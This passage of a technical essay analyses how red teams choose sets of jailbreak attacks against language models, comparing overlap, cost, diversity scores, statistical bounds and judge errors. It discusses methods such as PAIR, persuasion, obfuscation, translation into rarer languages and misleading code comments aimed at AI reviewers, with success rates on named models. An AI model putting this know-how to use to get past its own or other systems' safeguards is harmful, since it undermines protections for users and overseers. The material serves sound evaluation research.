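| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 95.3% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 48.7% | 31% |

Variants with different amounts of scrambling overlapped much less. On Qwen3-0.6B, the six unscrambled variants broke 83 requests and the six with the lightest scrambling broke 12. No other variants worked. The two groups together broke 85 requests, so they shared 10, about as many as expected by chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same groups broke 31 and 16 requests and shared 4, compared with 5 expected by chance.

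Mistral-7B shows the same pattern. Six variants with different amounts of scrambling and the same number of examples covered 96% of the requests, slightly more than the 94.4% expected if the variants succeeded independently. The average correlation over all 36 variants would hide this difference between the two settings.

The overlap between the two kinds of attack is harder to determine. On Qwen3-0.6B, PAIR failed on 7 requests and bijection learning failed on 15. Both could have failed on anywhere from 0 to 7 of the same requests, and we would expect about one if their failures were independent.

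### Three attacks or three tries?

Using three templates also means making three runs. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repetition alone can raise the ASR of any jailbreak if responses are partly random and one success is enough. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), the measured success rate rose as more responses were sampled, but each extra response added less. Some of the gain from three templates may therefore come from having three tries, so the fair comparison is with three fresh runs of the best template.

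Maple and colleagues ran each template only once at each depth, so they can't make that comparison, but their rates put limits on the answer. Three runs of the best template would together break the fewest requests if every run broke the same ones, and the most if all requests were equally hard, because the runs would then be independent.

| Target | Rounds | Three templates | Three runs of the best template | Correlation at which they tie |
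|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 48% | 24% to 56% | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 88% | 69% to 97% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 66% | 35% to 73% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 93% | 75% to 98% | 0.30 |

The last column assumes that the best template's success rate follows a Beta distribution over the requests, the smooth spread of difficulty from the previous section. Three different templates cover more requests than three runs of the best template if the correlation between two runs of that template is above the value shown, and fewer if it is below.

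The six unscrambled variants of bijection learning are close to six repeated tries, so they give a rough idea of the likely correlation. Under the same Beta assumption, their unions imply correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 on all three targets. These figures come from a different attack, but they fall in the range where either choice could do better. So it's quite possible that a team would have done just as well on these models by running the appeal to authority three times.

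The previous section's inequality for mixed pairs extends to three attacks, so one run of each template is expected to cover at least as much as three runs of a single template, averaged over the role-play, logic and authority templates. Mixing templates therefore makes sense for a team that doesn't know which one is best, though a team that does know may still do better by repeating it.

The PAIR results also allow a comparison by number of queries, since one round of each of the three templates takes three queries per request and three rounds of a single template take at most three. On Mistral-7B, one round of each template covered 48%, while three rounds of a single template covered 53%, 55% or 69%, depending on the template. On Qwen3-0.6B, one round of each covered 66%, and only the appeal to authority did better over three rounds, at 75%. With a budget of three queries, a team that knew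 the best template would have done better by refining it than by trying all three once. Each new round of PAIR uses the previous refusal, so refining a template is different from repeating an attack from scratch.

The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the number of tries changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts was enough to reverse one such ranking. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose one attack always succeeds on the same 40% of requests, and another has an independent 30% chance of success on each try at any request. With one try, the first attack wins, 40% to 30%. With three tries, the first still succeeds on 40% of requests, but the second succeeds on about 66%.

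Repetition may matter less on the best-defended models. As a baseline, Timm and colleagues sent each request to each model ten times without any attack, and counted the request as broken if the judge found at least one answer compliant. They report that almost every request about chemical weapons or explosives still got no compliant answer from any model. Repetition may still help a jailbreak that sometimes works, so this baseline doesn't replace the comparison with repeated runs of the best attack.

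The Gray Swan contests suggest that repeated tries by one person are far from independent. Participants made about 1,260 attempts each on average, and 2.8% of all attempts succeeded, yet only 26% of participants succeeded at least once. If attempts were independent, about 11 per person would have been enough to reach that share. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because some people may have made only a handful of attempts while others made many thousands. Participants also differ in skill, and models differ in how easily they break.

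### Four kinds of attack on frontier models

Mistral-7B and the other targets in those experiments are small and fairly easy to break. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three much stronger models from Anthropic on 7,826 requests in ten harm categories. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified it as one.

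The study used four kinds of attack:

- a tree search, which tries many rewrites of a request and develops the promising ones
- PAIR
- persuasion, which reframes the request once and doesn't use the target's answers
- fixed obfuscation, such as encoding the text or splitting it up

Only the tree search and persuasion ran in full on all three models. Their success counts limit how many requests the pair can have broken together:

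| Target | Tree search | Persuasion | Smallest possible union | Union if independent | Largest possible union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 667 | 235 | 667 | 882 | 902 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 393 | 33 | 393 | 424 | 426 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 685 | 597 | 732 | 1,230 | 1,282 |

Franco also gives counts for each harm category, which raise the smallest possible union for Fable 5.1 above the tree search's total of 685. In criminal and economic requests, for example, persuasion broke 160 and the tree search broke 115, so together they broke at least 160. Adding up the larger count in every category gives 732.

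For Fable 5, the overlap hardly matters, because persuasion can add at most 33 requests. For Fable 5.1, persuasion could add anywhere from 47 to 597, so a team choosing a second attack for that model would need to know how many requests both attacks broke. Franco kept the verdict on every apparent success, so counting these requests wouldn't require new tests.

The category counts give a partial estimate of the effect of shared difficulty on Fable 5.1. If the two attacks were independent across the whole test set, about 52 requests would be broken by both. If they were independent only within each category, about 63 would be. Differences in difficulty between categories would therefore reduce the union by only about 11 requests. Any large overlap would have to come from differences within categories, which can be large. On psychological manipulation, one of 55 subcategories, the two attacks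 had a combined success rate of 45.6%.

Empty responses are one possible source of overlap. Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of the attempts with these two attacks, Fable 5.1 to 24% and Opus 4.8 to 9%. If the same requests got empty responses under both attacks, this would act like the shared filter in the previous section. If the blocked requests differed between the attacks, using both would get around some of the blocking.

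Obfuscation attacks show that novelty isn't enough. Franco made 46,956 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with six of these attacks, which succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Even if every success was on a different request that no other attack had broken, the six together would add only 1.0 percentage points of coverage on Opus 4.8 and 0.2 on Fable 5.

Which attack is worth adding also depends on the model version. The success rate of persuasion rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Part of that rise may be due to the newer attacker model Franco used for Fable 5.1, but a set chosen from the Fable 5 results could easily have left out persuasion, which was useful against Fable 5.1.

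### Hundreds of jailbreaks with the same weak points

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested a much larger pool. They compared 1,000 random combinations of techniques with 500 that an experienced red-teamer had built from the same techniques, and counted how many were universal jailbreaks in at least one of five risk areas.

| Target | Universal, out of 1,000 random | Universal, out of 500 expert-guided |
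|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. But the expert-guided attacks tended to succeed most on the same combinations of model and risk area as random search. Across the ten combinations (two models and five risk areas), the average success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of weaknesses that random search already exposed, rather than finding a different kind of weakness.

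The evidence for that conclusion is fairly coarse because the rank correlation compares average success rates over whole risk areas. Two attacks could have the same average in every area and still break entirely different requests within each one. The correlation is also based on only ten points from two models, so a difference in overall weakness between Grok and Gemini would help raise it.

Universal jailbreaks for the same risk area must overlap heavily. Each one breaks at least 54 of the area's 72 requests, so any two break at least 36 of the same requests, and the second adds at most 18. Once a team has found one, collecting hundreds more adds little coverage in that area.

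None of the 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in the random and expert-guided pools was universal in biology. This is strong evidence that attacks tend to fail in the same risk areas. But many attacks that each succeed on a tenth of the biology requests could together cover nearly all of them. The study's first screening, which used eight requests per area, would have discarded most such attacks.

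We can infer little about union coverage from the lack of a universal jailbreak, as Franco's results illustrate. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, but Franco's tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. The studies used different requests, and Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a target's answers. They did so because of the cost, although they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models.

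In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with as many as 99.4% when they used one fixed attack. When a single attack succeeds that often, a second attack can add at most 0.6 percentage points, however different it is.

### Discounting near-duplicates

Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. Their simplest estimate divides the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, puts the cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,000, if random search can find one at all.

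The simple average treats ten variations on one idea as ten separate discoveries. A second estimate tries to correct for this:

cost = (price of one test) × (tests per candidate) × (candidates in the pool / expected number that work) × (redundancy factor)

The redundancy factor depends on how many techniques the candidates share. Timm and colleagues calculate the similarity of each pair by dividing the number of techniques that both candidates use by the number that at least one uses. They leave out any technique found in every candidate. If two candidates each use three techniques and share two of them, they use four different techniques in total, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

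These similarities then replace outcome correlations in an effective sample size. If ten candidates are equally likely to work and every pair has a similarity of 0.5, they count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, distinct candidates. The redundancy factor is 5.5, so the estimated cost is that many times as high as for ten candidates with nothing in common.

With this method, the estimates for Grok 4.5 range from $102 to $206 in the four risk areas where random search found a universal jailbreak. For Gemini 3.1 Pro they range from $307 to $581. The redundancy factor accounts for only part of the increase over the simple averages, because this method also includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably.

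The correction assumes that attacks using similar techniques succeed and fail on the same requests. It would treat two candidates with no technique in common as fully distinct even if they succeeded on exactly the same requests, and two that differed in one technique as near-duplicates even if that technique changed which requests they succeeded on. Timm and colleagues could have directly compared the recorded successes of candidates that had been through the same tests.

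It is also unclear whether near-duplicates should increase the number of tests an attacker needs. If 10 out of 1,000 candidates work and an attacker tests them in random order, finding the first working one takes about 91 tests on average. That is true whether the ten are copies of each other or unrelated, because one success is enough.

Similarity matters when it isn't yet clear which candidates work. If the promising candidates are near-duplicates that tend to succeed or fail together, they are more likely to all fail, so an attacker should expect a longer search. The size of the effect depends on how strongly their outcomes are correlated, which counting shared techniques estimates only indirectly.

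## Can overlap be judged from how different the attacks look?

A red team often has to choose attacks without a success table for the target. The target may be new, or the attacks may come from separate papers that report only ASRs. The team then usually picks attacks that look different from each other, hoping they will succeed on different requests.

### Measuring visible difference

The most common measure is the distance between text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance is 1 minus the similarity. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming toolkit with 37 attack methods, scores a method's diversity as the average distance between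 its successful prompts.

These distances depend much more on the request than on the attack. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model combine 50 harmful requests with a range of attack strategies. In one comparison, prompts with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. Two attacks can therefore seem far apart just because one prompt is about poison and the other about fraud.

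Song and colleagues remove the directions that identify the request before they measure distances. This changes the diversity ranking of ten automated attackers a lot, with TROJail moving from sixth to first. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, uses a simpler method, replacing goals, names and account numbers with placeholders. It also warns that superficial edits can inflate the distances.

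A second measure is the number of attack categories a set covers, such as role-play, encoding and persuasion. This can be circular if the same taxonomy was used to generate the attacks, which is why *AutoPI* checks its category counts against embeddings. A set with a high count can also have gaps. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that public test sets for hidden instructions together cover most individual categories but leave many combinations untested.

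The third measure is the share of components that two attacks have in common, as in FAR.AI's redundancy factor. Components can be much finer than categories. For example, Song and colleagues label conversations using a dictionary of 397 strategies.

### Two rules for choosing a varied set

A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a random way of drawing sets in which similar items rarely appear together. Zhang, Jing and Wan (2024), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance*, used one to decide which prompts to keep during a search. Each attack has a quality score q, which could be an estimated ASR, and each pair has a similarity s. The probability of drawing a and b together is proportional to

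q(a)² × q(b)² × (1 − s²)

For larger sets, the last factor becomes the determinant of the table of similarities. This determinant is the squared volume of the box that the attacks' arrows span, which is close to zero when arrows are nearly parallel. In practice, a team usually looks for the most probable set of k attacks instead of drawing a set at random.

The logarithm of this probability score is submodular. Adding an attack changes it by the logarithm of the squared distance from the new arrow to the space spanned by the arrows already chosen. That space grows with the set, so the distance never increases. But the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so adding an attack can lower the total, and the 1 − 1/e theorem doesn't apply directly. Multiplying the whole table by a large enough constant fixes this without changing which set of k is best, provided that no arrow is an exact combination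 of the others. The resulting guarantee is weak because it applies to the logarithm. If the best set scores 10 on the rescaled logarithm, greedy selection is guaranteed only about 6.3, and its determinant could be 40 times smaller than the best.

Facility-location coverage takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. It tries to make every attack in the pool similar to at least one chosen attack:

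score of S = sum over all attacks i in the pool of [ highest similarity between i and any attack in S ]

With non-negative similarities, this score is monotone and submodular. A new attack raises the total only where it is a closer match than any attack already chosen, so its gain never increases as the set grows. Greedy selection therefore has the full 1 − 1/e guarantee. The benchmark-selection objective in Smola's experiments was of this type. Facility location favours typical attacks because a cluster of 100 near-copies counts 100 times, whereas a DPP favours unusual ones.

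The facility-location score equals the number of requests broken if it sums over requests instead of attacks and takes its similarities from the success table. Otherwise, it differs from F because it uses resemblance instead of recorded successes.

### Four attacks and ten requests

Suppose a pool has four attacks: a story, a piece of code, and two versions of one template that differ in a single sentence. A filter in front of the target recognises requests 5 to 10 in almost any wording. The story, the code and the first template each succeed on requests 1 to 4. The second template gets past the filter and succeeds on requests 5 to 8, but the model refuses the rest. Each attack succeeds on four of the ten requests, an ASR of 40%, so quality scores can't separate them.

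| Pair | Similarity | DPP factor (1 − s²) | Facility-location score | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, code | 0.10 | 0.99 | 2.40 | 0.4 |
| Story, template 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 3.15 | 0.4 |
| Story, template 2 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 3.15 | 0.8 |
| Code, template 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 3.15 | 0.4 |
| Code, template 2 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 3.15 | 0.8 |
| Template 1, template 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.8 |

The DPP's most probable pair is the story and the code, which look the most different but break exactly the same requests. The two templates look almost identical and break twice as many requests, but the DPP is only about a tenth as likely to draw that pair. Facility location has four tied pairs, two of which reach 0.8 while the other two reach only 0.4.

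Even if greedy selection finds the best set under either rule, that set may reach only half of OPT. If the filter had stopped the story and the code on every request, and the team had no ASRs to show this, the DPP's choice would have had no coverage. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that a DPP gives no general guarantee about coverage.

A guarantee would carry over only if the substitute score tracked F closely. Suppose every set's score lies between c × F and d × F, for some positive c and d. If greedy selection reaches 63% of the best score, the set it picks has an F of at least 63% × c/d of OPT. If the score is always between half of F and twice F, this guarantees only about 16% of OPT. But a team can't find c and d without knowing F.

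### Both cases in real tests

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests. One was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers. It blocked 98% of the plain requests, 98% of the prompts with a strange-looking string attached, and 96% of the fluent prompts written by an automated search. Another safeguard, which looks for improbable text, blocked every prompt with the strange string and none of the fluent ones. The difference in appearance hardly affected the guard model but decided whether the other safeguard blocked the prompt, and a team can't tell from an embedding distance which kind of safeguard it is facing.

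They also ran the fluent search three times against Vicuna-7B, a weakly defended open model, with no safeguards. Each run drew on the same stock of sentences, but any two runs shared at most 2% of their prompts. Even so, the outcome correlation between runs averaged 0.62. With an ASR of 74%, two runs with this correlation would together cover about 81% of requests, compared with 93% if they were independent. On the better-defended Llama 2, the correlation averaged 0.30, but the three estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

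Conversely, similar attacks can succeed in different cases. Maple and colleagues found this among the variants of bijection learning on Mistral-7B. *ALIBI* (2026) studied misleading code comments that make AI systems overlook security flaws. It applied greedy selection to ten types of comment, counting each combination of a flaw and a detector as one case. The best type, which imitates step-by-step reasoning, worked in 367 of the 433 cases that any type could break. The next four picks all imitated software testing tools and added 62 more. The third pick was the weakest of the tool types on its own, but it worked in some cases where the stronger ones failed. A limit of one attack per category would have allowed only one of these four, adding at most 36 cases.

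### Do diversity scores predict added coverage?

No published study seems to have directly compared how different two attacks look with how much coverage one adds to the other. Available studies mostly compare an attack's diversity with its own success.

*OpenRT* reports diversity scores for attack methods tested on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Across the 16 methods with stated scores, diversity and ASR are somewhat related, with a rank correlation that works out at about 0.43. But Mousetrap scored only 0.17 for diversity and had an ASR of 97.5%, while TreeAttack scored above 0.70 and had an ASR of 11%. Oddly, one method has a diversity of 0.60 and an ASR of zero, which is impossible if the score uses only successful prompts. *Guardians of the Agentic System* (2025) compared ASRs with simpler measures, such as the share of unique phrases, and found no clear, consistent relationship.

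The results from Song and colleagues address the question more directly, because they include success rates after one try and after ten. The ten-try rate is the union coverage of ten prompts from the same attacker. If more varied prompts overlap less, diverse attackers should gain more from the extra tries. The table covers 520 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of requests unbroken after one try that were broken within ten.

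| Attacker | Diversity | One try | Ten tries | Share of the rest broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROJail | 0.350 | 44.8% | 65.8% | 38% |
| CoFiBreak | 0.344 | 82.7% | 98.8% | 93% |
| Crescendo | 0.236 | 35.2% | 85.8% | 78% |
| GOAT | 0.220 | 8.5% | 55.2% | 51% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.212 | 33.5% | 86.3% | 79% |
| X-Teaming | 0.212 | 24.2% | 90.4% | 87% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.171 | 16.2% | 72.7% | 67% |
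| SEMA | 0.143 | 77.2% | 97.1% | 87% |
| ActorAttack | 0.134 | 9.2% | 28.1% | 21% |
| ADV-LLM | 0.005 | 63.7% | 93.8% | 83% |

The rank correlation between diversity and the last column is zero. TROJail has the most varied prompts but gains less from extra tries than every other attacker except ActorAttack, while ADV-LLM writes nearly identical prompts and gains more than most. When Song and colleagues sent the same prompts to GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.47. With only ten attackers, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, but a real relationship of moderate size could easily go undetected.

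The comparison is also imperfect because the attackers differ in strength, and a strong attacker will break more of the remaining requests whether or not its prompts vary. And it concerns ten prompts from the same attacker, while a red team wants to know about overlap between different attacks.

### When more diversity means less success

Several papers report a trade-off between diversity and attack success rate (ASR). In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write attacks for 14 categories of harm, then told it to avoid topics it had already used. On average, the number of distinct topics among successful prompts rose from 196 to 225, but the ASR fell from 21.1% to 16.3%. Training the model on its own successful attacks raised both, to 321 topics and 48.4%. Among the trained versions, the trade-off was mild. Removing near-duplicates from the training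 data raised the number of topics from 182 to 346 and lowered the ASR from 56.2% to 52.5%.

A lower average ASR doesn't necessarily mean lower coverage, as Chen and Karger's search results showed. (Hu and colleagues report a figure called coverage, but it is the share of harm categories in which the ASR exceeds 10%.) Song and colleagues have more relevant evidence, from 30 requests with five tries each. They trained their attacker with a reward for success and an extra reward for diversity. The five tries together broke all 30 requests with a small diversity reward, 28 with the reward they adopted, and 22 with about twice the adopted reward. In this small test, more variety past some point reduced union coverage itself.

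Other papers find that diversity helps, but they don't test a fixed set of attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that adding DPP selection to their search raised its ASR on Llama 2 from 39.0% to 42.3%. The search ends with a single prompt for each request, so diversity helped it find a better prompt but wasn't part of the final attack. *MAD-MAX* (Schoepf, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) mixes attack styles from different categories and filters out near-identical prompts. It succeeded on 96% of 50 requests against GPT-4o, compared with 44% for the method it builds on. But it also adds a library of 129 attack styles and a step that merges promising prompts, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from diversity.

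### Attacks written by the same language model

Many automated attacks use a language model to write their prompts, and attacks written by the same model might fail on the same requests. *SEMA* (2026), which describes one of the attackers in the table above, found that a single trained attacker tends to settle into a narrow style. Fourteen attackers from separate training runs produced more varied prompts, with an average embedding distance of 0.38, compared with 0.29 and 0.47 for two established methods. Embedding distance measures differences in wording and doesn't show whether the attackers fail on the same requests.

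*OpenRT* used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for every attack that needed a helper model. The ASRs on GPT-5.2 still ranged from 0% to 99%, so much depends on the method and not just on which model writes the prompts. But ASRs don't show whether attacks fail together. The nearest evidence comes from outside jailbreaking, in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where programs written by AI coding agents failed together far more often than they would by chance. It would be unsurprising if attacks did too, but nobody seems to have checked.

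### A test of the link

A direct test would need perhaps 40 attacks from several categories, run on the same few hundred requests. At least two language models should each write a version of every attack. Comparing two different attacks written by one model with two models' versions of the same attack could then separate the effect of the model that wrote the attack from that of the method.

They would remove the request from the text and calculate all the distances before looking at any results. Forty attacks make 780 pairs, and they would test whether the distance between two attacks predicts how much coverage the second adds, after accounting for both ASRs.

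Alotaibi and Ahmed used two controls that would be useful here. They repeated the same attack to measure how strongly its runs agree, as a baseline for the agreement between different attacks. They also estimated how hard each request was, since hard requests make any two attacks look correlated. In their data, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

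The last step would be to choose attack sets of equal size and cost by DPP, by facility location, by category and by highest ASR, and compare their union coverage on new requests. If the varied sets don't cover more requests than the highest-ASR set, visible difference isn't worth using for this purpose. FAR.AI could run part of this test on its existing records, which include the techniques in each attack and the requests it succeeded on.

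## How far can a choice made from limited tests be trusted?

A success table records how one judge scored the attacks on the requests and target the team tested. The team then relies on its chosen set for other requests and often for another version of the model. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients. Similarly, the set that did best in the table may not do best on new requests or a new version of the model.

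### Too few requests

Let F(S) be the true coverage of a set S of attacks over the whole population of requests, and let F̂(S) be its coverage of the requests in the table. Suppose F̂(S) is within ε of F(S) for every set of k attacks. Let G be the set of k attacks that greedy selection picks from the table, and let O be the set of k attacks with the highest true coverage, so F(O) = OPT.

1. F̂ is itself a union coverage, so the greedy guarantee holds for it exactly. The best set in the table scores at least F̂(O), and therefore F̂(G) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × F̂(O).
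2. The estimate for O is at most ε too low, so F̂(O) ≥ OPT − ε.
3. The estimate for G is at most ε too high, so F(G) ≥ F̂(G) − ε.

Putting these together,

F(G) ≥ (1 − 1/e)(OPT − ε) − ε = (1 − 1/e) OPT − (2 − 1/e) ε

Since 2 − 1/e is about 1.63, an ε of 0.05 lowers the guarantee by about 8 percentage points. If OPT is 90%, the guarantee falls from 57% to 49%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of requests needed. For one set fixed in advance and n requests drawn independently, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The team needs all the estimates to be good at once, and the chance that at least one is bad is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). With 50 attacks and k = 5 there are 2,118,760 sets, so for 95% confidence

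n = ln(2 × 2,118,760 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.05 this is about 3,650 requests.

| Sets to estimate | Requests for ε = 0.05 | ε with 360 requests | ε with 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set, fixed in advance | 740 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| All sets of 5 from 50 attacks | 3,650 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| All sets of 10 from 1,500 attacks | 12,300 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

With 100 requests, sampling error could lower the chosen set's success rate by 49 points, and the guarantee is worthless unless OPT is above 78%. A larger pool requires relatively few extra requests, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets. Going from the second row to the third multiplies the number of sets by about 7 × 10^18 but the number of requests by only 3.4.

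The bound is conservative. It assumes that every set covers about half the requests, the coverage at which sampling error is largest. It also adds up the chances of error as if the sets had nothing in common, although many share four of their five attacks. And it requires a good estimate for every set, including millions of weak ones that greedy selection would never pick.

A bound that uses the variance can require fewer requests. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (Staib, Wilder and Jegelka, 2018) uses one such bound, Bernstein's inequality. Suppose a set's true coverage is 90%, and we want to be sure that the table's estimate is at most 5 points too high. Again allowing for all 2.1 million sets, we need about 3,500 requests with Hoeffding's inequality and about 1,700 with Bernstein's.

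Staib and colleagues also change what the algorithm maximises. They subtract a penalty from each set's average score that grows with the score's variance across samples, so the algorithm prefers sets it can estimate reliably. For a table of 0s and 1s, this makes no difference unless coverage is so low that the penalty cancels it out. The variance is F̂(1 − F̂), which depends only on F̂, so the set with the highest coverage still scores best. The penalty could matter when the cells hold probabilities. A set that breaks every request half the time and a set that always breaks half the requests both have 50% coverage, but the first is much easier to estimate from a few requests.

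### The chosen set looks better than it is

Suppose 50 attacks are independent and each has a true ASR of 20%. Any five of them then cover 67% of requests, so it doesn't matter which five the team picks. But on a sample of 100 requests, greedy selection starts with the attack that scored highest by chance, with about 29 successes instead of the expected 20. Each later pick is the attack that, again by chance, succeeded on the most remaining requests. By a rough calculation, the final set's measured coverage would be about 87%, 20 points too high. With 3,650 requests, it would be about 71%.

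The choice cost this team nothing, since every set was equally good. The harm comes when the team reports 87%.

The remedy is to choose the set on some of the requests and report its coverage on the rest. The set is then fixed before it is tested, so the first row of the table applies and 740 test requests are enough for ε = 0.05. Under the usual normal approximation, about 250 are enough if coverage is near 80%. A team with 360 requests could choose on 240 and test on 120, for a margin of about 7 points either way.

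The held-out requests have to differ in substance from those used to choose the attacks. If some are only paraphrases, the test will overstate how well the attacks work on new requests. If the team swaps an attack after seeing the held-out result, it can't use the same requests to test again, because they have become part of the selection.

If requests are scarce, the team can split them into five parts, choose a set of attacks using four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The average result shows how well the selection method does with four-fifths of the requests, but not how well any single set does, since each round may pick a different one.

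### False successes look like complementary attacks

More requests won't fix a bad judge. If a judge wrongly passes a share f of failed responses, independently each time, then k attacks that all fail on a request still get it marked as broken with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the same formula for repeated attempts and notes that a 1% error rate per attempt becomes 39.5% over 50 attempts. With ten attacks and the FAR.AI judge's overall false-positive rate of 2.3%, the formula gives the 21% chance of a false success mentioned in the first section. Timm and colleagues found that this judge's false-positive rate was 7.6% for chemical weapons and below 3% for everything else. At 7.6%, ten useless attacks would appear to break 55% of the chemical weapons requests.

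The judge's mistakes do more harm when they are independent across attacks. If the judge made the same mistakes on the same requests whatever the attack, ten attacks together would falsely appear to break no more requests than one. When the mistakes are independent, each attack appears to break a few requests that the others missed, and greedy selection favors attacks that appear to do this.

Suppose a team with 360 requests and 1,500 attacks has chosen ten attacks, and 200 requests are still unbroken. Of the 1,490 attacks left, one breaks 8 of those requests and the rest break none. With FAR.AI's error rates, the judge would count 10 or 11 requests as broken by the working attack on average, about 6 of them correctly. It would count 4 or 5 for a typical useless attack. But the highest count among the 1,489 useless attacks would be about 13, so greedy selection would usually choose the attack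 with that count instead of the one that works.

Held-out requests help here too, because the lucky attack will be credited with only its usual 2.3% of the unbroken requests the next time. They don't remove the average error, however. If ten attacks truly cover 50% of requests, the held-out figure will be about 60%. A team that knows f and believes the errors are independent can correct for this by working backwards (ignoring missed successes):

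F = (measured F − m) / (1 − m), where m = 1 − (1 − f)^k

f is hard to know because it depends on the attack and the target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels, using five attack methods on four open models. People considered only 1,437 of the responses (22%) harmful, although an automated judge had rated all of them harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. One of them, JailJudge, scored a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

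"Coin flip" is a bit harsh as a general description. The sample excluded responses that the first judge had rejected, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. That is probably part of why FAR.AI's judge did better, agreeing with people 89% of the time. But the hard cases are the ones that matter for a union, because one false success is enough to mark a request as broken.

The attack with the most tries per request, up to 10,000, gained most from this. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate (ASR). *A Coin Flip for Safety* then multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its apparent successes that were real, which gave the same attack the lowest ASR.

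The paper recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of apparent successes are real, independently of each other, one gives a 22% chance that an attack really works on the request, and five give about a 70% chance. Greedy selection doesn't favor collecting several, because a second success on the same request adds nothing to a set's score. It tends to build sets in which many requests have only one apparent success.

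Adding judges helps less than it sounds, because they tend to be wrong about the same responses. When three of the judges misjudged a response, the fourth was also wrong far more often than usual, so a panel can agree on a wrong verdict.

### A different judge, a different set

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the answers with three judges: a keyword rule that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model, Qwen3-30B, following written criteria. The ASRs below are averages over the three models.

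| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation came first under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help with the request either.

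A team using the keyword rule to choose a set of attacks for Vicuna could have chosen badly. Under that rule, translation succeeded on all 50 requests, so greedy selection could have picked it first and stopped, because no other attack would have added to the count. The language model judged that translation had succeeded on only 3 requests and persuasion on all 50.

The language model's verdicts may still be wrong. Nobody had checked them in this setting, and the same model also wrote the persuasion prompts. The classifier wasn't uniformly stricter, since it scored translation far higher and nested fiction far lower than the language model did.

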